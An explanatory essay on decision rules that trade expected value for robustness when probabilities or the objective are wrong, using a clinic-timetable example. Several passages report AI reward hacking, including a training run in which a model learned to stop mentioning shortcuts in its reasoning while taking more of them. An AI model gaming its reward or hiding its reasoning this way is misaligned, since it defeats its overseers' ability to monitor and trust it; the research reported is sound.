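# Decision rules that give up expected value for robustness to a wrong objective

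## Expected value and the two ways its inputs can be wrong

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it can't be sure of the outcome. Under the standard rule, expected value maximization, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by that result's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli applied the idea to gambling in 1738. Two centuries later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few basic axioms will choose as if it followed the rule.

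Maximizing expected value requires probabilities and a measure of how good each outcome is, and either can be wrong. Statisticians, economists, engineers and AI researchers have proposed other rules that accept a lower expected score in return for some guarantee when an input is wrong. They developed most of these rules to handle wrong probabilities. A wrong measure of goodness is a different problem, and it is far from obvious that the same rules protect against it.

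### The standard rule

Take a clinic that uses a piece of software to plan its day. The *options* are the timetables the software can choose. A *state* is a way the world might turn out that the choice does not affect, such as whether one of the doctors is ill. An option and a state together fix an *outcome*: so many patients seen, so many sent home. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a state is, and a *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. The *expected value* of an option *a* is then

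EV(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*,

where p(*s*) is the probability of the state and u(*a*, *s*) the utility of the outcome that option *a* produces in it. Suppose a timetable scores 75 when all the doctors are well and 50 when one is ill, and that the chance of illness is 0.2. Its expected value is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. To maximize, the software computes this number for every timetable and returns the one with the largest, an operation that mathematicians write as "arg max". Most optimization is some variant on it, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note.

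Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, recall that utilities are unique only up to a positive linear transformation. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Differences in utility can be compared within one utility function, but an outcome with a utility of 40 on one function need not be as good as an outcome with a utility of 40 on another.

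Many agents act repeatedly. A *policy* specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might meet. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of these numbers. Engineers train many AI systems this way, using a method called reinforcement learning. The reward function plays the same role as utility in a single choice, and it can be wrong in the same ways.

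### Risk and deep uncertainty

A clinic manager with ten years of records knows roughly how often the doctors call in sick, and someone else with the same records would arrive at nearly the same figure. Decision theorists call this *risk*, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are not in dispute.

With a new virus, though, one epidemiologist might put the chance of an outbreak at 5 percent and another at 40, with neither able to show that the other is mistaken. The clinic then faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning that nobody can defend a single probability distribution (a full assignment of probabilities to the states). The clinic may still know something about the probabilities. Jansen and colleagues distinguish three cases: one precise distribution, partial information, where a whole set of distributions fits the evidence, and no probabilistic information at all. When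 a decision rule guards against every distribution in such a set, the set is called an *ambiguity set*. It is often built around a single best estimate, the *nominal model*. For the clinic, the ambiguity set might be every outbreak probability from 5 to 40 percent, with a nominal model somewhere in the middle.

Jansen and colleagues observe that the great majority of work on imprecise probabilities treats the agent's beliefs as uncertain but takes the utility function as given. They consider this a mistake, since false confidence about utilities can spoil a decision just as false confidence about probabilities can. They instead use an ambiguity set of utilities, which contains every utility function that fits what the agent's preferences reveal.

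### Proxy utility and true utility

The clinic's managers want their patients to do well, but the software cannot compute that, so they have it count completed appointments. The count is a *proxy utility*, the utility or reward function that the designers give the agent to score its options. The *true utility* measures what the designers or their principals want, and the agent does not observe it. If the proxy ranks some options differently from the true utility, the agent has a *misspecified objective*.

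Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its central passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not produce a production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

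The designers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty measured how much its reasoning mentioned them, and training reduced those mentions. Google compared this with a similar run in which mentions stayed roughly level after engineers hid the reasoning. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the 26 percent, since a model can learn shortcuts from an ordinary task reward with no pressure on its reasoning.

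AI engineers call this *reward hacking*, though they often use the term loosely for any shortcut to a high score. A stricter sense is more useful for comparing decision rules, in which the agent raises the proxy utility while the true utility falls below what some trusted way of acting, the *reference policy*, would have achieved. The reference policy might be a record of human demonstrations. The AI security firm Gray Swan measures reward hacking in the looser sense, counting how often an agent takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Its rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*.

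### Four timetables

The clinic's choice is small enough to write out in full. The software has four timetables to choose from:

- A packs the day with two-minute appointments.
- B uses ten-minute appointments and fills every slot in advance, so patients who walk in without a booking go home unseen.
- C uses fifteen-minute appointments and keeps a few slots open.
- D uses fifteen-minute appointments in the morning and sees anybody who turns up in the afternoon.

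The software scores the timetables by V1, the number of completed appointments. The managers never wrote down what the appointments were for. They may care about V2, the health of the patients a year later. Or, because a hospital next door handles anything serious, they may care about V3, how soon a person who turns up sees somebody. The last column gives the *base distribution*, the share of past days on which the clinic's experienced receptionists picked each timetable. This is the form a reference policy takes in a one-step choice.

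| Option | V1 (proxy): appointments completed | V2: health a year later | V3: speed of being seen | Base frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two-minute appointments | 100 | −200 | 60 | 0.01 |
| B: every slot booked ahead | 70 | 40 | 20 | 0.19 |
| C: a few slots open | 50 | 45 | 40 | 0.50 |
| D: open afternoons | 40 | 38 | 42 | 0.30 |

To read across a row is to assume that the three utilities share a scale, which utility theory by itself does not supply.

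An expected value maximizer picks A. If the managers care about health, this is a disaster, because two-minute appointments miss serious illnesses. A is then worth −200, whereas the receptionists' habits would have brought 0.01 × (−200) + 0.19 × 40 + 0.50 × 45 + 0.30 × 38 = 39.5. This is reward hacking in the strict sense. If the managers care about speed, A is the best option, worth 60 against the receptionists' 37. V1 is still misspecified in that case, since it ranks B second and V3 ranks B last, but the error does no harm because a maximizer acts only on the top-ranked option, which happens to be right. The software has only the V1 values, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

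### Why maximizing makes errors worse

Errors in the scores may average out across all the options, but they don't for the option the agent chooses.

Suppose an agent faces 100 options that are in truth equally good. Its estimate of each carries an independent error with a normal distribution, mean zero and standard deviation 1. No single estimate leans either way. But the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the winner's estimate will on average overstate its value by 2.5 standard deviations. In general, for *n* equally good options, the expected overstatement is

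*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*x*) the chance that a single error falls below *x*. For three options the integral comes to 0.85 and for 30 to about 2, the figures that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. For 1,000 options it is about 3.2. A wider search makes the disappointment larger, though slowly.

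James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It doesn't require a normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the direction of the bias directly from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, and connects the bias to overfitting in machine learning. The options don't have to be equally good either, although the curse is worst when they are. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give simulated results for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85. At one standard deviation, it is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98 percent of the time. Their original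 paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so it overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the distance grows.

When the options really are equal, overstating the value of the chosen one leads only to disappointment, since every other choice would have been just as good. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the agent can end up with a worse option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a hypothetical example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Maximizing steers an agent that trusts the labels towards the boxes it knows least about, so it takes the one labelled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

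Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent writes down a prior, a distribution for how the true values are likely to be spread, and then pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, the noisy ones hardest. If true values have mean *m* and variance τ², and an estimate *V* has error variance σ², the corrected value in the normal case is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

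Correcting the estimates with the right prior and error model removes the predictable disappointment. It doesn't always improve the agent's choice, because if every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, the correction doesn't change the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related point about randomized experiments, where the best correction for an inflated winner depends on whether the decision-maker wants an honest forecast or low regret, meaning a small shortfall against the best available option.

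The remedy also has a condition that is hard to meet. Demski and Garrabrant point out that trusting the Bayesian estimate makes sense only under realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some weight to the truth. They doubt that any prior can be trusted to account for the faults of a proposal that a powerful search has optimized to score well under that same prior.

Systematic errors are worse than noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a decision-maker sets a treatment level between 0 and 1, and the true outcome peaks at *t*₀. The data come from random assignment, the analyst splits the sample as good practice demands, and the fitted model is accurate and calibrated on past data. Yet the level that maximizes the model's forecast has a true outcome of zero. The model is accurate where the data lie, but the optimization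 picks a level elsewhere. The forecast for that level is (1 + *t*₀)/2 of the best achievable result, or 90 percent when *t*₀ is 0.8.

The clinic example has the same structure. If V2 is the true utility, V1 overstates D by 2 points, C by 5, B by 30 and A by 300. The overstatement averages only 11.8 points over the days the receptionists planned, so a manager who checked the count against patients' health on those days would probably have been satisfied with it. But the maximizer chooses A, where the overstatement is 300 points.

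This pattern is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Demski and Garrabrant, following a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant, list four mechanisms behind it. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy selects partly for the noise. This is the optimizer's curse. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal went together, as happens with both the treatment level and timetable A. In *causal* Goodhart, the agent changes something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy. Roughly, the regressional kind appears under the weakest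 optimization and the adversarial kind only under the strongest, so success against noise is poor evidence of safety under stronger optimization.

The initial gap can be tiny. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a slight tilt in one reward score among many led ChatGPT to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, a harmless habit that nobody had asked for. ChatGPT offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that playful style favoured creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit then grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers outside the personality, where the reward had never applied.

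### Where the parallel between the two errors ends

Expected value is a sum of products, probability times utility, so an error in either factor distorts it. In theory, treating the identity of the true utility as part of the state reduces the two errors to one. The columns V2 and V3 in the clinic's table then become two states of the world, "the managers care about health" and "the managers care about speed", and the table becomes an ordinary decision problem with an unknown state. The agent can average over the two states if it has probabilities for them, or, if it has only a set of probabilities or none, apply whatever rule it would apply to an unknown outbreak.

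This is mathematically sound, and several of the robust rules depend on it, but it obscures a difference in what the agent can learn. The agent finds out each day whether a doctor was ill, so if its probabilities for illness are wrong, it will see its forecasts fail and can correct them. A wrong utility isn't exposed in this way, because the proxy gives a perfect score even to the day on which A went catastrophically wrong. The software can read in the clinic's records that it completed 100 appointments, and eventually how the patients fared, but not that the managers wanted health rather than speed.

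Evidence about the true utility has to come from somewhere else, usually from people's judgments. Demski and Garrabrant draw on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to explain why the source of this feedback matters. If feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, a corrupted situation can produce false feedback that makes it look good. The agent can learn the right values if the feedback comes from other situations, even when some of it is false. Learning the true utility is therefore possible, but it requires a feedback channel that somebody has built for the purpose, and some errors in the objective can't be repaired by any decision rule.

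The two errors also differ in what a robust rule counts as bad. If the software uses mistaken probabilities q instead of the true probabilities p, its estimate for an option is off by Σ (q(*s*) − p(*s*)) · u(*a*, *s*), which can't exceed the gap between that option's best and worst scores. A timetable that scores 75 on good days and 50 on bad ones can therefore fall short of its estimate by at most 25 points, as measured by V1. An error in the utility has no such limit, and for A it was 300 points.

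Now suppose that A scores 100 under V1 in every state, because two-minute appointments leave so much slack that the remaining doctors get through the list even when a colleague is ill. A's expected proxy utility is then 100 under any distribution the software considers. If the clinic enlarges the ambiguity set from "illness has a chance between 0.1 and 0.3" to "illness has any chance at all", the worst case for A is still 100. No ambiguity set over states lowers A's worst-case score, because the software uses V1 to score every case.

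A robust rule can even push the agent towards the bad option. Imagine a fifth timetable that is good for patients and completes 120 appointments when everyone is well but only 40 when a doctor is ill. If the chance of illness is 0.2, its expected count is 104, and a plain maximizer of V1 would choose it over A. A cautious agent that allows for a chance of illness above one in four would find that the timetable's worst-case expected count is below 100 and switch to A, which always scores 100. This caution would be reasonable if the count were what mattered. A looks dangerous only if the ambiguity set includes V2.

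## Maximin, minimax regret and aversion to ambiguity

Suppose someone gives the clinic's software all three columns of the table and says that the managers care about one of them, but can't say which one or how likely each is. If the software again treats the columns as states of the world, it needs a rule that works without probabilities. The best-known such rules date from around 1950. Their inventors had ordinary states in mind, such as whether a drug works, but the arithmetic is the same here.

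### Rules that need no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, a rule under which the agent scores each option by its worst outcome and takes the option with the best score. In symbols, the agent chooses *a* to maximize min u(*a*, *s*), where the minimum is over all states *s*. The worst cases are −200 for timetable A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 38 for D, so the agent picks C.

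The software can raise this guarantee a little by randomizing. If it runs C with probability 4/9 and D with probability 5/9, its expected score is at least 41.1 whichever column is the right one. Statisticians prove results like this by imagining a game in which Nature picks the state to hurt the agent. In the standard argument, which Lim and Park (2026) describe in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Nature's best strategy is a *least favourable prior*, and the cautious agent's choice is also the best choice for an expected value maximizer who believes that prior. For the clinic, this prior gives health a probability of 2/9 and speed 7/9. These numbers come from the payoffs and the menu, not from evidence about the managers, and nobody has to believe them.

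In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less gloomy rule, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes:

H(*a*) = α · max u(*a*, *s*) + (1 − α) · min u(*a*, *s*).

The weight α represents optimism, and α = 0 gives maximin. For the four timetables, the rule picks C when α is below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.88, and A above that. Outcomes between a timetable's best and worst don't affect its score, so B's value for health could drop from 40 to 21 without changing B's score.

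*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reconstructs a theorem of Hurwicz's which suggests that ignoring the middle cases is hard to avoid. Suppose that preferences are transitive, that they respect a weak form of dominance, that it doesn't matter which state carries which utility, and that merging two states makes no difference when each option has the same utility in both. Such preferences must ignore everything between the best and the worst case. If the agent must also prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better, the conditions contradict one another. A commenter on the post concluded that an agent without probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases.

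Leonard Savage's rule, *minimax regret*, uses more of the table. The *regret* of an option is its shortfall against the best option for the same state,

R(*a*, *s*) = max u(*b*, *s*) − u(*a*, *s*), with the maximum over all options *b*,

and the agent picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if the count matters | Regret if health matters | Regret if speed matters | Greatest regret | Greatest regret without A |
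|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 245 | 0 | 245 | – |
| B | 30 | 5 | 40 | **40** | 22 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 | **20** |
| D | 60 | 7 | 18 | 60 | 30 |

The rule picks B when A is available. If the clinic removes A, the rule picks C, even though it would not have picked A. A is the best timetable for both the count and speed, so the rule compares the other timetables with A on those two measures. Removing A lowers the best available count from 100 to 70, which makes C's shortfall smaller.

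If the agent can randomize, minimizing its greatest expected regret again gives A some probability. It would run A with probability 0.11, B with 0.67 and C with 0.22, which lowers its greatest expected regret from 40 to 31. If health is what matters, this mixture has an expected value of only 14, compared with 39.5 for the receptionists. The agent accepts a small chance of disaster because it counts a missed gain on the appointments the same as a loss of health.

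### Menu dependence

Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a change in what else is available shouldn't reverse an agent's ranking of two options. Maximin satisfies it, since the worst outcome of C is 40 whatever else the clinic could do. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same contrast for agents that use a set of probabilities. In its example, a regret minimizer is indifferent between three actions, but strictly prefers one of the other two once the first becomes unavailable.

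This violation makes the rule open to manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. Suppose the clinic has only B, C and D left, and a colleague who likes D proposes a timetable worth 0 for the count, 0 for health and 92 for speed. Nobody wants this timetable, but it raises the greatest regret of B to 72 and of C to 52, so D wins because its greatest regret is only 50. The paper also proves that every rule based on regrets has this weakness unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

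*Maximin Safety* (2015) uses an axiom under which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state does not change minimax-regret choices. The colleague's trick therefore worked only because the proposed option really was the fastest. The axiom also rules out the decoy effect, in which a shopper moves towards a product because a slightly worse version of it is on the same shelf.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

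Maximin and minimax regret ignore whatever the agent knows about the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people know something about the probabilities, but not enough to determine a single distribution. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version in which an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball, and the agent chooses between bets that pay 10 or nothing.

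| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| f2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| f4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20/3 |

Many people prefer f1 to f2 and f4 to f3. No probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring f1 implies that black is more likely than red, whereas preferring f4 implies that red or yellow is more likely than black or yellow, and therefore that red is more likely than black. The pair of choices breaks Savage's *sure-thing principle*, that the comparison of two bets shouldn't depend on states in which they pay the same. Both choices favour the bet with known odds, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers it reasonable as well as common, at least when the stakes are high.

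Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard model in 1989. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the agent has an ambiguity set C of probability distributions and values an option *f* at its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(*f*) = min ∫ u(*f*) d*p*, with the minimum over all *p* in C.

For the urn, C contains every distribution in which black has probability 1/3, and the last column of the table gives the values. The model becomes expected utility if C contains only one distribution, and maximin if C contains every distribution.

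Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the *independence* axiom, which requires that an agent who prefers *f* to *g* also prefers a coin toss between *f* and a third option *h* to a coin toss between *g* and *h*. But mixing options can hedge. A bet on red alone and a bet on yellow alone are each worth 0 to this agent, while a coin toss between them is worth 10/3, because one bet gains what the other loses in a bad urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only when *h* is a sure payoff, which cannot hedge anything. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) presents this weaker axiom, *certainty-independence*, alongside the axioms for regret, which have to refer to the menu.

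An agent's choices alone don't separate how uncertain it is from how much it dislikes uncertainty, so C may not represent its beliefs. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies a method for recovering such a set from a researcher's choices. The recovered set contains each distribution P for which the researcher is at least as cautious as someone who minimizes expected loss under P. But Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, points out that the same choices can often come from an agent with a larger set who gives some weight to the best case, as in Hurwicz's rule.

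### Penalties instead of a hard boundary

Maxmin expected utility treats every distribution in C as fully serious and ignores every distribution outside it. *Variational preferences*, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, soften the boundary. The minimum now runs over all distributions, but each carries a penalty:

V(*f*) = min { ∫ u(*f*) d*p* + c(*p*) }.

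An implausible *p* gets a large c(*p*), so it lowers an option's value only if the option does very badly under *p*. Setting c to 0 inside C and to infinity outside gives maxmin expected utility again.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used a special case in macroeconomics. Their *multiplier preferences* start from one nominal model *q* and set c(*p*) = λR(*p*‖*q*), where R is relative entropy, also called KL divergence. The minimum then has a closed form,

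V(*f*) = −λ log ∫ exp(−u(*f*)/λ) d*q*,

and a small λ means great distrust of *q*. For the earlier timetable that scores 75 or 50, setting λ = 25 lowers the value from 70 to 67.6, and the distribution that attains the minimum raises the chance of illness from 20 to 40 percent. As λ grows the value returns to 70, and as λ shrinks it approaches 50, the maximin score.

### From "one of my models is right" to "none may be right"

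An agent with a set of models usually assumes that one of them is correct. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Their example is a policymaker with several climate models, each of which has scientific reasons behind it and each of which simplifies. They call these the *structured* models and collect them in a set Q. All other distributions are *unstructured*: nobody proposes them as theories, and they serve only to test what happens if the theories are off. The criterion is

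V(*f*) = min over *p* of { ∫ u(*f*) d*p* + min over *q* in Q of c(*p*, *q*) },

where c(*p*, *q*) is a statistical distance that is zero only when *p* = *q*. An unstructured model counts for less the further it lies from the nearest structured one.

Exchanging the two minimizations shows two kinds of caution. The agent first computes a robust value for each structured model in Q, allowing for errors in that model, and then takes the lowest of these values. The first step reflects fear that none of the models is right, and the second reflects aversion to ambiguity about which one is.

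In the clinic, let Q contain every chance of illness from 0.1 to 0.3. Maxmin expected utility values the 75-or-50 timetable at 67.5, its expected score when the chance is 0.3. Adding the inner layer, with relative entropy and λ = 25, lowers the value to 64.6. The minimizing distribution gives illness a probability of 54 percent, which is well outside Q, so the criterion adds a penalty for its distance from the set. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) show that for a wide class of divergences the value can be computed using only integrals under the models in Q, without a search over unstructured models. If the distance is chi-squared, the criterion is the lowest value over Q of the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, for options on which this formula respects dominance.

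The axioms concern two preference relations. One includes only comparisons that the agent could defend to other people, so it may leave some pairs unranked. The other governs actual choice, so it must rank every pair. *Consistency* requires the agent to follow a defensible comparison wherever it has one. *Caution* requires it to take a sure payoff unless it can defend the uncertain option as at least as good. Two further axioms tie both relations to Q. For instance, if two options are practically certain to give the same result under every structured model, the agent must be indifferent between them.

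Together with standard technical conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the agent uses the criterion above, so anyone who rejects the formula must reject at least one of these assumptions. The paper also proves that, within this family, the agents that always follow a unanimous ranking of two options by the structured models are exactly those that use maxmin expected utility. An agent that chooses by the worst case over a set of models therefore doesn't fear that the whole set is wrong. Certainty-independence rules out that fear, so the paper replaces it with a weaker version. The axioms don't determine the size of λ or what belongs in Q.

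The 2025 version also drops caution, which allows other ways of combining the robust values, including a Bayesian average. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) likewise has separate parameters for the ambiguity an agent perceives, its attitude to that ambiguity, and its fear that its family of models omits the truth. Formenti applies the 2025 criterion to games played repeatedly with partial feedback. In equilibrium, each player responds to a set of conjectures that the feedback can't refute. Better feedback shrinks the set of equilibria, but changing the players' aversion to uncertainty doesn't consistently shrink or enlarge it.

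### Too much caution

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin in 1975, in a dispute with the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin ranks actions by their worst outcomes, however unlikely. Nearly every action could end in disaster, so a person who followed maximin would refuse almost everything worth doing. Harsanyi's example was a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. The good job requires a flight and the plane might crash, so a New Yorker who followed maximin would take the dull job.

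A defender can give up the premise that unlikely outcomes count in full. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 10 and a fatal crash −10,000. If every distribution in the ambiguity set puts the chance of a crash at one in 100,000 or less, the worst expected value of going to Chicago is 99.9, well above New York's 10. This is a good answer when somebody can justify such a limit. Under deep uncertainty, there may be no limit that anyone can justify, and a wrong one can lead to a bad choice. If the clinic assumes at most a 5 percent chance that its managers care about health, the worst expected value of A is 0.05 × (−200) + 0.95 × 60 = 47. C's is 40, so the software chooses A and returns to two-minute appointments.

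Maximin can also be too cautious even when no outcome would be disastrous. It would reject a timetable worth 1,000 for the count, 1,000 for health and 39 for speed in favour of C, because the timetable's worst score is one point below C's. Minimax regret would choose the timetable, and avoiding this kind of excessive caution is the main attraction of measuring regret.

### Changing plans and refusing information

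Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection concerns choices made in sequence. They grant for the sake of argument that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They add that a rational agent revises its beliefs only in response to facts and shouldn't be embarrassed by what its preferences imply once new facts arrive.

Suppose an agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins 10 if it has guessed correctly between black and red. Guessing red amounts to f4, with a worst-case value of 20/3, and guessing black amounts to f3, with a worst-case value of 10/3, so the agent plans to guess red. Before guessing, it learns that the ball isn't yellow. It updates each distribution in its set, and the chance of black now lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case value is now 10/3 for guessing black and 0 for guessing red, so the agent guesses black instead.

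An agent that foresees this would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, and on these figures it would pay up to 10/3 to avoid finding out. An agent that doesn't foresee it may pay a small fee to set up the plan, switch to black, and end up with less in every state than if it had aimed for black from the start. It could instead discard whichever distributions would make it change its mind, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show with a similar bet that its later choice then depends on a sunk cost.

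In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the examples but not the conclusion drawn from them. A theory can fully keep only two of three things: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what is still possible, and plans that the agent will carry out. Expected utility gives up the first. In his view, an agent that refuses the news isn't averse to information, because refusing is also its only way to commit to guessing red. If it could commit to a plan in advance, information would never have negative value, since the plan could ignore it.

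This answers the charge that the theory is incoherent. Whether avoiding information is tolerable depends on the agent. Engineers can often make a program stick to a plan, which removes the reason to avoid information. Where they can't, the behaviour is worrying in software whose objective may be wrong, because people's corrections are also information and the software might avoid them too.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret aside, but Lim and Park find a related problem in both that rule and maximin. If an agent starts from every possible distribution, and each state could have produced the data it sees, then updating those distributions gives back every possible distribution, so the agent learns nothing. Its original plan remains optimal under the least favourable prior, updated on the data. But that prior came from the decision problem, so a regulator who has just read a drug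 trial may see no reason to act on it and may abandon the plan. Lim and Park's alternative rules avoid such reversals by starting with a forecast of the data, which is less than a full prior but more than maximin requires.

### Does robustness depend on the menu?

The objection to menu dependence assumes that how good an option is doesn't depend on what else is available, and that choosing an option means judging it the best. Nehring accepts the first assumption but rejects the second. An agent needs a robust rule only when its judgments about which option is better don't settle the choice. It then assesses how well it can defend a choice from this particular menu, and that defence can legitimately refer to the alternatives.

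Nehring's illustration is Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Living by a faith yields 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if there is none. A secular life yields −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. The evidence favours no faith over another, so the only even-handed way to be religious is to pick a faith at random. With *m* faiths, that yields −11 + 20/*m* on average if some god exists, which is worse than −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. The secular life is then better whether or not a god exists. But this argument depends on the other faiths being available. If the government bans all but one, choosing the remaining faith need not be inconsistent with having chosen the secular life before.

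This is a persuasive defence of menu dependence in general, but a weaker defence of minimax regret in particular. In Nehring's case the rival faiths matter because the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, whereas the colleague's absurd timetable changed the clinic's choice without bearing on how well B, C or D would serve anyone. Nehring proposes a different rule. It rescales each option's expected utility under each extreme distribution so that the worst admissible option scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then maximizes the lowest score. Applied to the three columns without randomizing, this rule picks C whether or not A is available.

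### A utility function that nobody doubts

All of these models take the utility function as given. In this literature, "model misspecification" means that the probabilities are wrong. In Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' theorem, as in Savage's, the function u comes from the decision maker's own preferences, so there is no separate true utility from which it could differ. Software with a proxy utility does have a separate true utility. The software's choices reveal the proxy, V1, which takes the place of u in every formula above. Neither a larger ambiguity set nor a penalty on distributions therefore lowers the score of an option that V1 rates at 100 in every state. Maximin led the clinic to avoid A only because someone had included V2 in the table.

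## Distributionally robust optimization

An agent with maxmin expected utility needs an ambiguity set, but the theory doesn't specify how to build one from data or how to find the worst case among infinitely many distributions. Operations researchers and statisticians work on both problems under the name *distributionally robust optimization*. The agent still chooses the option *a* that maximizes the lowest expected utility E_P[u(*a*, *z*)] over all distributions P in the set, where *z* is the uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's number of walk-in patients. Most papers minimize losses instead of maximizing utilities, which only reverses the signs.

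*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes a single distribution, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and optimizes for the worst *z* in some range. This is maximin again, and it is often too cautious. Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of distributions, so it keeps some of the probabilistic information without relying on all of it.

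### Scarf's inventory problem

The idea predates both its name and Soyster's paper. In 1958, Herbert Scarf published *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, about a buyer who must order stock before knowing demand.

Suppose the clinic orders flu vaccine before the season starts. A dose costs *c*, brings in *p* if a patient takes it, and is worthless afterwards. If the clinic knew the distribution of demand, it would order enough to cover demand with probability η = 1 − *c*/*p*. Scarf assumed that the buyer knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The order with the best expected profit under the worst such distribution is

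*q* = μ + (σ/2) · (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η)),

or nothing at all if η is below σ²/(μ² + σ²). The clinic therefore orders more than the expected demand when running one dose short costs more than having one left over, and less in the opposite case, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) points out.

With a mean of 50, a variance of 50 and a price ten times the cost, η is 0.9 and the clinic orders 59.4 doses. The worst distribution for that order puts probability 0.9 on a demand of 47.6 and probability 0.1 on a demand of 71.2.

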